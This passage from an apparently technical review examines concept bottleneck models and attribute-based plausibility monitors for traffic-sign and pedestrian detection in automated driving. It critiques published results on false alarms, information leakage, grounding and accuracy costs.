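The network labelled the priority-road sign "no entry" but predicted neither a colour nor a shape for it, which breaks two rules. A monitor would flag the sign, and the vehicle could ignore the label.

The roadwork sign and the ice warning pass all five rules. The network gave each of them the attributes of another real sign, so no rule about what signs look like can reject them. The network also wrongly reported a red border on the sign that ends an 80 km/h limit, and this passes because the rules allow one border colour. The rules therefore catch one of the four published mistakes. Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not report how many of the 342 test images with a wrong attribute the rules would flag.

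The rules are loose enough to accept 48 combinations of 4 main colours, 4 shapes and 3 border options (red, white or none), including a blue octagon. A stricter monitor could flag any list that matches none of the 43 official descriptions. A list with every attribute right would always pass, so false alarms could come only from the 57 images with a right label and a wrong attribute, about 0.5% of the correctly labelled images. But even this monitor would not flag the roadwork sign or the ice warning.

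A monitor would need information from outside the sign to catch the roadwork error. The system in the study operates on highways, where yield signs rarely face traffic already on the main road. A monitor with a map could therefore flag "yield" as suspicious even though the attributes are consistent.

### A second network that checks each box

Instead of testing a network's attributes against rules, engineers can have another network predict attributes and compare its conclusion with the detector's. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built such a checker for cars and pedestrians in 2023. It is a small concept bottleneck model, and it works in four steps:

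1. It cuts each of the detector's boxes out of the image and scales the crop to a standard size.
2. A filter turns the crop into a map of edges that changes little with colour and lighting.
3. The bottleneck predicts ten attributes and computes a class from them.
4. If this class differs from the detector's, the checker raises an alarm.

Five attributes belong to people (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). If the detector reports a person but the checker finds a wheel, a door and no body parts in the same crop, those findings give a readable reason for the alarm.

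Keser and colleagues trained both halves of the bottleneck jointly on Broden, a general image collection with labels for object parts. On Broden's test images, the checker's accuracy was between 90% and 95% for each attribute. It classified 87.4% of people and 90.3% of cars correctly, slightly below the 89.3% and 91.4% for a bottleneck without the edge filter.

The filter was more useful on damaged images. In simulated fog of medium severity, the checker still classified 85% of people correctly, compared with 35% for the plain bottleneck. In snow, the figures were 65% and 35%. However, the plain bottleneck scored between 33% and 35% on people for all nine kinds of damage, even a change in brightness. This suggests that its output was much the same whatever the damage, so it may be a poor baseline.

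The more relevant test used boxes from real detectors. Keser and colleagues ran the YOLOv5 detector on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and the SqueezeDet detector on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. A box counted as an error if its overlap with a labelled object was below 0.5 for pedestrians or 0.7 for cars. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that flagged a real error, and recall is the share of errors that raised an alarm.

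| Images | Checker | Object | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | trained on Broden only | pedestrian | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| COCO | trained on Broden only | car | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| KITTI | trained on Broden only | pedestrian | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| KITTI | trained on Broden only | car | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| KITTI | tuned on SqueezeDet's errors | pedestrian | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| KITTI | tuned on SqueezeDet's errors | car | 0.81 | 0.56 |

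Without tuning, the checker missed nearly all the errors, partly because many of them were badly placed boxes around real objects. A crop that shows half a person may come from a box placed too far to one side, or from a correct box around someone half hidden by a tree, and the checker cannot distinguish the two cases.

The checker should do better with hallucinated objects, meaning boxes that touch no labelled object of their class, but on COCO it flagged only 4% of about 3,000 hallucinated people. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 of the hallucinated objects it missed and found that most were due to missing or inaccurate labels, so the detector had often been right. The true recall is therefore probably higher, and they suggest using the checker to find faulty labels.

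For the last two rows, they labelled SqueezeDet's boxes on about 3,700 KITTI images as right or wrong and trained the checker further on the cropped boxes. Recall rose from 0.01 to 0.95 for pedestrians and from 0.07 to 0.56 for cars. Some caution is appropriate because KITTI comes from recorded drives and they split the images at random, so similar views of the same street may have ended up in both training and testing.

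The checker was compared only with a plain bottleneck and with its own untuned version. The detector's confidence score is another obvious baseline, because wrong boxes often have low scores and raising the confidence threshold would remove some of them without a second network. It is still unknown whether the checker finds errors that a higher threshold would not remove.

### What independence gains and loses

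The checker needs only the image and the boxes, so engineers can attach it to any detector that reports the same classes. They can also test the checker separately, which is easier with a small network. Because the checker learned from different images than the detector, it may not share the detector's mistakes.

The attributes come from the checker, not the detector. If the detector reports a person and the checker finds a wheel, a door and no body parts, those attributes explain why the checker disagreed, but not why the detector reported a person. When the two agree, the attributes don't show that the detector relied on a head or legs. Both networks also use the same camera image, so glare or a dirty lens can cause errors in both at once.

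Tuning makes the checker less independent of SqueezeDet. A checker that has learned SqueezeDet's typical errors may need retraining after every SqueezeDet update, which Keser and colleagues wanted to avoid. Tuning may also change what the attributes mean. The new labels recorded only whether a box was right, so training could alter the "leg" unit to predict errors better even if it then predicted legs worse. The published attribute accuracies were measured on Broden before tuning, so they would not show such a change.

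### Must every pedestrian have a body part?

A detector that already predicts body parts can check its own boxes with almost no extra computation. Feifel introduced his rule against boxes without a body part for use in the conventional detector with an added body-part branch.

The rule is best suited to catching ghost detections, which are boxes unrelated to any real pedestrian. It rarely catches a box that is too large or has shifted sideways, because such a box usually still contains an arm or a leg. One body part is also weak evidence in a crowd, because it may belong to the person behind.

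Discarding a pedestrian box because the network detects no body parts in it is risky. If the pedestrian is real and the network has missed the parts, the system discards a correct detection. A cautious planner would keep the box and mark it as doubtful, though the vehicle would then sometimes brake unnecessarily.

### Objects that the detector missed

None of the checks on boxes can catch an object that the detector misses, because that object has no box and therefore no attributes to check. Keser (2023) acknowledges this limitation in his doctoral research plan, *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*. The detector's output triggers the checker, so the checker can find only false positives. He proposes building the check into the detector to reduce missed objects as well, and later comparing views from several vehicles.

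A checker can find a missed pedestrian only if it also examines parts of the image where the detector drew no box. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested this idea on two already trained detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Without changing the detectors, they attached simple classifiers to the detectors' internal features, one each for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Each classifier produces a map of where its body part appears in the image.

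Their main rule is that a body part must belong to a person. It reverses Feifel's rule, so it can reveal people the detector missed. They apply it to every pixel using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In one version, the alarm value for a pixel works out as:

alarm = body part × (1 − person)

Here "body part" is the combined value from the five maps, and "person" is the confidence of the detector's person box at that pixel, or 0 if there is none. If the maps give 0.9 for a leg and a person box with a confidence of 0.95 covers the pixel, the alarm is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. Without a box, it is 0.9. Under ordinary yes-or-no logic, body-part values of 0.51 and 0.99 would count the same.

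Single pixels are often wrong, so the monitor averages the alarm over 33 × 33 pixel windows, each roughly as tall as a head in these images. It uses the highest average as the alarm value for the whole image.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the monitor on everyday photographs from COCO, not on road scenes. On one measure, it did only modestly better than chance. The probability that an image with a missed person got a higher alarm value than an image without one was about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and up to 0.70 for EfficientDet, where chance is 0.5.

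They also report that the monitor found at least 98% of EfficientDet's faulty images with a precision of at least 0.60. This result is probably weaker than it sounds, because the monitor may have raised an alarm on nearly every image. The scores that strongly favour recall are the same for every version of the monitor, with or without fuzzy logic. Mask R-CNN's score of 0.975 is what a monitor would get by raising an alarm on every image, given that 27.7% of the images were faulty. EfficientDet's score would fit the same explanation if about 58% of its images were faulty. An alarm on every image would then have a precision of 0.58, close to the reported minimum of 0.60.

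A stricter setting, with a high alarm threshold, looks more useful. At least 95% of the alarms for EfficientDet were right at that setting, but the monitor was sure to find only a tenth of the faulty images. Fuzzy logic helped mainly when nobody had tuned the threshold. At the default of 0.5, it raised EfficientDet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to 0.59. With the best threshold for each method, the scores were almost equal.

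The body-part maps overlapped poorly with the labelled areas. For Mask R-CNN, the overlap ranged from 0.12 for wrists to 0.42 for eyes, and for EfficientDet it was lower still. The maps also depend on the detector's features. If those features contain no trace of a pedestrian, neither the box nor the maps will show one, so the monitor finds only people whom the network has partly recognised.

Even so, the rule helped explain some failures. Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the images that broke it most clearly and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people who were visually split by an obstacle, and it seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. Developers can collect more training images of such cases, and a false alarm does little harm when the vehicle isn't driving.

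A rule that flags any output containing legs but no person might have helped in the 2023 robotaxi crash in San Francisco, if the woman's legs appeared in the attribute output for long enough.

### False alarms add up

A monitor makes so many checks that even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. Suppose the detector reports 10 objects per frame and the camera delivers 30 frames a second. The monitor then makes 10 × 30 × 60 = 18,000 checks a minute, and with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it raises 18 false alarms a minute. A vehicle that braked for each of them would be unusable and could cause rear-end collisions.

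This problem is easy to miss in published figures. Keser and colleagues report less than 30% false alarms for their tuned checker, but this is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of correct boxes that raised one. If 100 out of every 1,000 car boxes were wrong, the tuned checker would flag 56 of them and about 13 correct boxes. At 18,000 boxes a minute, that would be about 230 false alarms a minute. The error share is invented, but a detector with fewer wrong boxes would still have the problem, because nearly all the checks would then be on correct ones.

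Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule that a person should have a body part. By their definition, only 0.03% of EfficientDet's person boxes were false, or three in 10,000. A monitor that caught all three but wrongly flagged 1% of the correct boxes would raise about 100 false alarms. In their tests, the rule ranked false boxes as more suspect than correct ones in roughly nine cases out of ten or more, but the best F1 score was only 0.25.

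Scanning the whole image further increases the number of checks. A photograph of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, reduced to a quarter of its width and height, has 131,072 cells. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per cell would produce about 131 false alarms in a single frame, which is why the averaging over windows matters.

Tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, can reduce the number of false alarms. The monitor could raise an alarm only if an object fails the check in three consecutive frames. If false alarms occurred independently, with a probability of 0.001 in each frame, the probability of three in a row would be one in a billion. At 18,000 checks a minute, the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 900 hours.

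Real false alarms are not independent, because a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car looks almost the same a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose that after one false alarm the next frame has a 90% chance of another. The 18 false alarms a minute would then come in about two runs averaging ten frames each, and 81% of runs would last at least three frames. Tracking would still help by treating each run as one event, but the vehicle would have to handle one or two events a minute instead of one every few weeks.

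Waiting for three frames also takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. The monitor could avoid some of this delay by storing attributes from earlier frames. If it had already found a head and legs on a pedestrian in twenty frames, one frame without them would be weak evidence that the detection was wrong. This works only if the tracker keeps an object's history when its class changes, which the Uber software in Tempe did not do. Feifel considers tracking "probably mandatory" for automated driving but leaves it out of his detectors to keep the analysis simple. The other monitors described here were also tested on single images.

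## Are the reported attributes the real reasons for the decision?

An attribute is a real reason for a decision only if the decision depends on it, meaning that a different value could have led to a different decision. The attribute must also be grounded, meaning that the network predicted it from the part of the image that shows it, such as predicting "red border" from the border.

To be a real reason for a decision, an attribute must influence the decision and be based on the right evidence. It can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose a driving network stops whenever it outputs "traffic light is red", but has learned to output this when it detects the brake lights of waiting cars. The attribute influences the action but is based on the wrong evidence. An attribute head can also use the right evidence but have no influence on the predicted class.

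| Design | Does the answer depend on the attributes? | Does the design ensure grounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute head beside the class | No | No |
| Bottleneck with hard attributes | Yes | No |
| Bottleneck with soft attributes | Yes, but the values may carry other information | No |
| Bottleneck with another route to the answer | Partly | No |
| Feifel's concept vectors for body parts | No, the boxes come from separate output units | Partly |

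Feifel's detector is better grounded because its training labels mark which pixels show a head or a leg. But a head nearly always sits above a torso, and the features for one cell also cover some of its surroundings, so the detector could still identify a head partly from the torso. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that concept vectors become entangled when attributes often occur together, which makes each vector harder to interpret on its own. Its method adds a loss that pushes the vectors towards right angles to each other.

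### A value for "triangular" that also encodes the class

Suppose a bottleneck has to tell yield signs from roadwork signs, and "triangular" is its only attribute. Both signs are triangles, so the network should do no better than a coin toss. But it uses soft values, and after joint training the attribute predictor gives 0.99 for yield signs and 0.95 for roadwork signs. The label predictor has learned to use the difference:

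score(yield) − score(roadwork) = 200 · (triangular − 0.97)

| Sign | Value of "triangular" | Score difference | Probability of "yield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.99 | +4 | 0.98 |
| Roadwork | 0.95 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Roadwork, after an engineer corrects the value to 1 | 1.00 | +6 | 0.998 |

The network now classifies both signs correctly, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the attributes, since both signs are triangular. But because the signs share that shape, it can't be the reason for the answer. Through an effect called leakage, the answer depends on whatever made the attribute predictor lower the shape value slightly for roadwork signs, probably the symbol.

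Joint training rewards a network for encoding the class in small shifts of an attribute's value. Lowering the value for a roadwork sign from 0.99 to 0.95 adds only 0.04 to that image's attribute loss, but using the shift to tell the signs apart cuts the class loss from 0.69 to 0.02. In the last row of the table, the engineer enters the true value and turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A similar effect may explain why corrections made Koh and colleagues' jointly trained X-ray network slightly worse.

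### How much information leaks

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee X-rays by training bottlenecks with only one attribute each. They compared these with an "oracle" that computed the arthritis grade from the true value of the same attribute. Averaged over the ten attributes, the typical errors were:

| Network with one attribute | Error in the grade |
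|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 |
| Independent training | 0.68 |
| Oracle with the true value | 0.69 |

A small lead over the oracle could be legitimate, because a soft value can express that a bone spur is only slight. But the jointly trained networks had too large a lead to be explained this way. With a single attribute, they did nearly as well as a network with all ten, which had an error of 0.42, so most of the information they passed on had little to do with the attribute.

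The sequentially trained networks also beat the oracle slightly, although their attribute predictors had never learned from the grades. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain how this can happen in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a bottleneck to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the attributes "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the images. Both attributes were therefore always "no", so the accuracy should have been 50%, but with sequential training it was 69%.

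The value for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so 9s and 0s get different values. The label predictor can learn from this difference even if the part of the model that produces the values was never trained on the answer.

Mahinpei and colleagues then used attributes with no meaning at all. They divided the space of images with random planes, labelled everything on one side of a plane "yes", and again predicted odd or even, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

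| Number of random attributes | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%, so good predictions from a long attribute list are weak evidence that the attributes matter. For example, the driving network of Echterhoff and colleagues, which uses 643 soft similarity values, might have predicted steering angles quite well from 643 irrelevant descriptions.

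### What the remedies give up

Hard attributes would stop the leak in the "triangular" example, because 0.99 and 0.95 both become "yes". But the label predictor then can't distinguish borderline attributes from clear ones, which may make it less accurate. Hard attributes can still carry hidden information, as the random attributes show, because a long enough list of yes-or-no values can identify a class whatever the values mean.

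Other designs add a side channel, which is a set of extra unlabeled units that are supposed to capture whatever the named attributes leave out. Sawada and Nakamura's driving network has nine such units. Mahinpei and colleagues tested the idea on invented data with three independent yes-or-no attributes, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave the network labels for only two of the attributes. Two attributes determine the answer only when they agree, so the best possible accuracy with strict yes-or-no values was 75%, but a jointly trained bottleneck with just those two units exceeded 90%. Its units carried information about the missing attribute and predicted it with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

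Adding a third, unlabelled unit lowered this score only to about 0.69. The new unit did not reliably represent the missing attribute, and in some training runs it carried information about the other two. A side channel therefore makes the decision depend less on the named attributes without guaranteeing that those attributes carry no extra information. A separate measurement would be needed to tell whether the 21 named reasons in Sawada and Nakamura's network leak information, since that network is trained differently.

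A method called concept whitening makes the attribute representations uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x². Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of their attributes from any of the whitened representations.

Independent training is the simplest protection, because a label predictor trained on true attribute values never learns to use small differences such as 0.99 versus 0.95. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck may work as intended only with this kind of training. However, the label predictor can't adapt to the attribute predictor's usual mistakes.

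### Attributes that always occur together

None of these remedies ensures grounding, which can fail when attributes always occur together in the training images, as the octagon and the word "STOP" do. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied this problem in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, using the same German traffic signs as Costa de Araujo and colleagues and, like them, 43 attributes assigned by class.

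For a given pair of attributes, one check splits the test images into those that show both or neither and those that show only one. A network that has learned the attributes separately should be about equally accurate on both sets. The sign collection contained the necessary images for only 18 of the 903 possible pairs.

From these, Heidemann and colleagues picked the digits 1 and 2, which occur together on the 120 km/h sign. Erasing the 1 from an image barely changed the output for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both. The network apparently used the 2 as evidence for the 1. However, the accuracy check conflicted with this, as it indicated that the network had learned the 2 less well than the 1. The outputs also varied considerably between training runs. The researchers suspect that further correlated features were involved.

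One experiment used generated images of simple 3D shapes to control the correlation between them. In one training set, a ring and a faceted ball always appeared together. On test images where the two shapes occurred independently, the network was 99.5% accurate for the ring but only 43.1% accurate for the ball. With a somewhat weaker correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, a test set with the same correlation revealed no problem, but removing the shapes from the images did.

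At a correlation of 0.94, giving extra weight in training to images that show only one of the two shapes raised accuracy for the ball from 71.9% to 80.6%. This method requires images of this kind, and there are none that show only the octagon or only the word "STOP", so developers would have to create them.

### The right attribute from the wrong place

A network can also use distant pixels when the attributes are independent. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) generated images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, each chosen independently. All their networks learned the task perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a position that most altered the predicted shape at that position. The prediction moved by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every network, and by more than 0.9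 in networks with seven layers.

This is a harsh test because the search can produce images that no camera would record. Masking parts of the image is a milder test. For a seven-layer network on these shapes, masking the right position changed the value by 0.50 on average, while masking another position changed it by only 0.05, which is roughly what should happen.

The networks did much worse on photographs of birds. Masking the body part that an attribute describes changed the attribute's value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for masking an unrelated part. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same even with the tail masked. On everyday photographs, where the attributes were whole objects such as bowls, the corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

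Heatmaps show a similar pattern. In examples from Margeloiu and colleagues, the heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the one for "leg colour" missed the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that several attributes often had nearly the same heatmap, and that a network could predict bill length without using the bill. Heatmaps do not always accurately show what a network used, so the masking results are stronger evidence.

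The fault may lie in the labels rather than in bottlenecks themselves. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against blaming the design before testing it on other kinds of data, such as individually labelled images. The usual bird labels apply to whole species, so a photograph can carry a label for the bird's tail even when the tail isn't visible.

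### Labels for the species or for the photograph

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that the species labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A network that predicted exactly what the annotators recorded would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. Ordinary bottlenecks scored about 95%, which suggests that they often predicted what is typical of a species rather than what the photograph shows. The annotators also made mistakes, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

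The attributes explain only part of the networks' success at naming species. A classifier that received the annotators' attributes for each photograph named 37.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 73% for a bottleneck trained on species labels. To find the source of the difference, the audit limited how much of the photograph each attribute value could draw on, and then measured how many species a simple classifier could recover from those values:

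| Region available for one attribute | Attribute accuracy | Species recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 96% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76% | 16% |

Much of the information about the species evidently came from outside the region that showed the attribute. A shape or pattern may not fit into a small region, and small regions don't guarantee grounding either. With species labels and 33-pixel regions, the network located head attributes near the head in 80% of cases but body attributes near the body in only 18%. It mostly used the head, the most distinctive part of the bird, as a substitute for the rest. With labels for each photograph instead of each species, the figures were 59% and 46%, so better labels reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

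### Recognising the sign and looking up its attributes

Traffic-sign datasets usually also include class labels, so a network can recognise the sign first and then output the attributes that belong to it, as a person might recall that a stop sign has eight sides. The attributes would all be correct whenever the network recognised the sign, but if it mistook one sign for another, it would list the other sign's attributes, as with the ice warning that Costa de Araujo and colleagues' network identified as "keep right".

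The labels and attributes in the study agree closely, but this would happen whether the network detected each attribute or derived the attributes from the label. Only the few images with a correct label and a wrong attribute suggest that the network didn't derive every attribute from the label.

Signs differ from birds in one important way. A bird often hides its tail, but a readable sign normally shows its plate, border and symbol all at once, so the catalogue description is usually true of the photograph. This makes the labels more accurate and the shortcut harder to detect, because ordinary photographs rarely distinguish a network that looks up attributes from one that detects them. The test images have to break the link between the class and its attributes:

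| Altered sign | Output if the network detects each attribute | Output if it looks them up |
|---|---|---|
| Roadwork sign with the border repainted grey | White, triangular, construction symbol | The same, plus "red border" |
| Construction symbol on a round blue plate | Blue, round, construction symbol | The list for some existing sign |
| Roadwork sign with an ice symbol instead | The list for the ice warning | The list for the ice warning |
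| Roadwork sign with the symbol covered | White, red border, triangular | Possibly the same, if it takes the sign for "yield" |

The last two alterations prove little because they produce the description of another real sign. Swapping symbols is informative only if no existing sign has the new combination. Some of the generated signs in *Attack logics, not outputs* meet this condition.

Testers would also need controls, because a strange sign may confuse even a network that normally detects each attribute. They should repaint an equally large area beside the sign and check that the reported attributes stay the same. They should also record whether changing one attribute of the sign changes the other reported attributes. If painting the border grey removes both "red border" and "triangular" from the output, the network hasn't learned the two separately.

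Restricting each attribute to a small region, as in the bird audit, would only partly help with signs. A model can't identify the class from a region that shows only the border, but it needs to see most of the plate to judge "triangular", and a distant sign may fit entirely within 33 pixels.

The other two driving tasks have different weak points. In BDD-OIA, crowd workers labelled each clip separately, so a network cannot look up the reasons in a catalogue. But a red light and the action "stop" usually occur together, so the network might infer the red light from other signs that the car should stop. Testers could check this by recolouring the light in recorded images. For pedestrians, labels that mark each body part's position discourage such shortcuts, and testers can cover the legs and check whether the network still reports them.

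### How much dependence is enough?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the evidence that leakage makes a network less interpretable is often inconclusive. Attribute lists in real applications are normally incomplete, and a network that relied only on the listed attributes would be too inaccurate to use. Some leakage is therefore benign, and he proposes a training objective that encourages this kind while keeping the network accurate and responsive to corrections.

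The argument is convincing for driving actions, because reasons such as "Obstacle: car" leave out the object's position, which the network needs. It is much weaker for traffic signs, because the catalogue attributes are enough to distinguish all 43 classes. Leakage would then only make up for attributes the network had failed to detect, and a reviewer needs to know about those failures.

The audit also measures partial dependence by training a simple classifier on the attribute values that a network reports and comparing its accuracy with the network's. For one popular variant, which represents each attribute by a vector, the network named 77% of the birds correctly and the classifier 70%. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 68% and 52%. The difference comes from information that the reported values don't contain. The same comparison on a driving network with a side channel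 would show how many of its actions the reported attributes can account for. For concept vectors, Lee and colleagues describe importance scores that estimate how much an attribute contributes to the network's decision.

Interventions test more directly whether the class depends on an attribute. If setting "construction symbol" to 0 changes the class from roadwork to yield, the class depends on that value. But this cannot show that the value is grounded in the symbol itself, because the class would change in the same way if the network had inferred the symbol from orange cones beside the sign.

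Engineers can test both requirements by combining an intervention with an altered image. They could repaint the border of a sign and check whether "red border" and the class both change. Then they would reset "red border" to its original value while keeping the repainted image. If the original class returns, the border affected the class through that attribute. If it doesn't, the repainting affected the class in some other way, perhaps through another attribute.

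### Do the attributes help people decide?

Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to the person who receives it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the concept bottleneck model, which used six attributes, was right on eight of them.

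| Help from the network | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with attributes the person could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the attributes improved people's accuracy by at most a few points over seeing the answer alone, and these overall differences were not statistically significant. The benefit was clearer on emails that the network had misjudged, where people who saw the attributes but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

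About a third of the people who could change attributes never did. On the sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed something and 79% of the time when they didn't. More motivated participants may have been more likely to make changes, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because changing attributes didn't improve results on the emails. They conclude that attributes help most when the task is hard, the attributes are easy to identify and people use them.

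Traffic signs have attributes that are easy to identify, but an engineer who reviews a missed roadwork sign can usually tell what it was at a glance. The engineer needs to find out why the network got it wrong, and the experiments with emails and sparrows don't measure whether attributes help with that. A more relevant study would give engineers recorded failures with known causes, show the attributes to only half of the engineers, and compare how often each group finds the faulty part of the network.

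## How much accuracy does the requirement cost?

Readable attributes are not worth requiring if they make the network misclassify more signs or miss more pedestrians. In the most thoroughly repeated test on a driving task, a concept bottleneck model for traffic signs made almost three times as many errors as an ordinary network. Pedestrian detectors became more accurate in some tests and less accurate in others, and many of the differences are small enough to be chance.

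### The dispute over a general trade-off

Feifel attributes the assumption that interpretability lowers performance to the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that there is no general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, especially for data whose features already have a meaning, such as a defendant's age or number of previous offences. She also argued that an interpretable model can be more accurate, because its developers can see what is going wrong and correct it.

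Camera images are a harder case because the network must first work out the attributes from pixels. The bottleneck also restricts the network, which can compute only some of what an ordinary network of the same size can. This restriction could never improve accuracy with unlimited data and perfect training, but with limited data it might, by keeping the network from relying on accidental patterns such as the scenery behind a sign.

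How much accuracy a bottleneck must lose depends on its attribute list. The catalogue attributes are enough to tell the 43 German signs apart, so any accuracy lost there comes from imperfect learning, which better training might fix. If a list of driving reasons is incomplete, training can't recover the accuracy lost because of the missing reasons.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues write that their loss on traffic signs contradicts research that argues against a general trade-off. It hardly does, since Rudin's position allows for losses on particular datasets. By the same logic, one detector that improves with attributes doesn't show that they are free. The published comparisons for driving tasks are mixed:

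| Task | Attribute design | Dataset | Baseline | Result (attribute design against baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Bottleneck with hard attributes | German traffic signs | Same backbone without a bottleneck | Accuracy 97.34% against 99.06% |
| Driving actions | Bottleneck with 21 reasons | BDD-OIA | Bottleneck with nine extra unlabelled units | Less accurate |
| Distance to the car ahead | Bottleneck with 643 descriptions | Comma2k19 | Ordinary image features | Average error 0.97 against 3.79 |
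| Steering angle | Bottleneck with 643 descriptions | Comma2k19 | Ordinary image features | Average error 0.70 against 0.03 |
| Street-scene segmentation | Bottleneck with object parts and materials | Cityscapes | Original network | About equal |
| Pedestrians | Four unnamed prototypes | CityPersons | Simplified detector | Log-average miss rate 13.78% against 14.90% |
| Pedestrians | Four unnamed prototypes | CityPersons | Full detector | Log-average miss rate 13.78% against 11.00% |
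| Pedestrians | Concept vectors for body parts | Synthetic street images | Ordinary body-part head | Ghost-based miss rate 2.44% against 2.71%, or 3.38% against 3.24% with another backbone |
| Pedestrians | Ordinary body-part head | Cityscapes | Detector without body parts | Ghost-based miss rate 0.24% against 1.16%, or 2.64% against 0.82% with another backbone |

The ghost-based miss rate is Feifel's own measure and covers only clearly visible pedestrians close to the vehicle. It cannot be compared with the log-average miss rate on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian boxes for the Cityscapes photographs.

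### Traffic signs: almost three times the errors

Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained the bottleneck and an ordinary network 50 times each, with different random starting values. The ordinary network had the same architecture as the attribute predictor but output the class directly. Its mean accuracy was 99.06%, compared with 97.34% for the bottleneck, a difference of 1.72 percentage points. The bottleneck misread 2.66% of signs, 2.8 times the ordinary network's 0.94%. On the 12,630 test images, that means about 336 errors instead of 119.

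Chance can't explain the difference. Accuracy varied between runs by about 0.5 percentage points for the bottleneck and 0.3 for the ordinary network, if the printed standard deviations are fractions, as they seem to be. Averaging over 50 runs almost eliminates this variation.

The bottleneck also lost more on signs with fewer test images. Recall averaged over the 43 classes, which gives rare and common signs equal weight, fell from 98.63% to 95.72%, a larger drop than in accuracy. For roadwork signs, recall was about 2% lower on average. The best bottleneck missed only one roadwork sign, but still did worse than the best ordinary network.

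The group concludes from the best runs that fine-tuning could shrink the gap considerably. However, the runs differed only in their random starting values, so the best results reflect chance, and the effect of fine-tuning remains untested. In the best runs, the bottleneck model reached 98.15% and the comparison model 99.55%, narrowing the gap from 1.72 points to 1.40, but the bottleneck model's error rate was 1.85 / 0.45 = 4.1 times the comparison model's.

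Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to their use of hard attributes and to having done little to optimise the network. Both reasons are plausible. To separate their effects, they would have had to train a bottleneck with soft attributes on the same signs, and some of the accuracy gained might have come from leakage.

### Driving actions, steering and street scenes

For driving actions, Sawada and Nakamura compared two forms of bottleneck, so their result doesn't give the full cost relative to an ordinary network.

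The performance of Echterhoff and colleagues' bottleneck, which they call "competitive", depends heavily on the task. On Comma2k19, a collection of mostly highway commutes near San Francisco, its average error in predicting the distance to the car ahead was 0.97, compared with 3.79 to 7.95 for three kinds of ordinary image features fed into the same second network. For the steering angle, its error was 0.70, more than ten times as high as with those features. GapFormer, an older ordinary network, was more accurate than the bottleneck on both tasks, with errors of 0.28 for distance and 0.08 for steering.

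On nuScenes, distance errors ranged from 1.31 to 26.5 with the ordinary features and were 4.21 with the bottleneck. The 20-fold difference among ordinary networks makes this comparison a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by requiring attributes. GapFormer was again more accurate than the bottleneck on both tasks.

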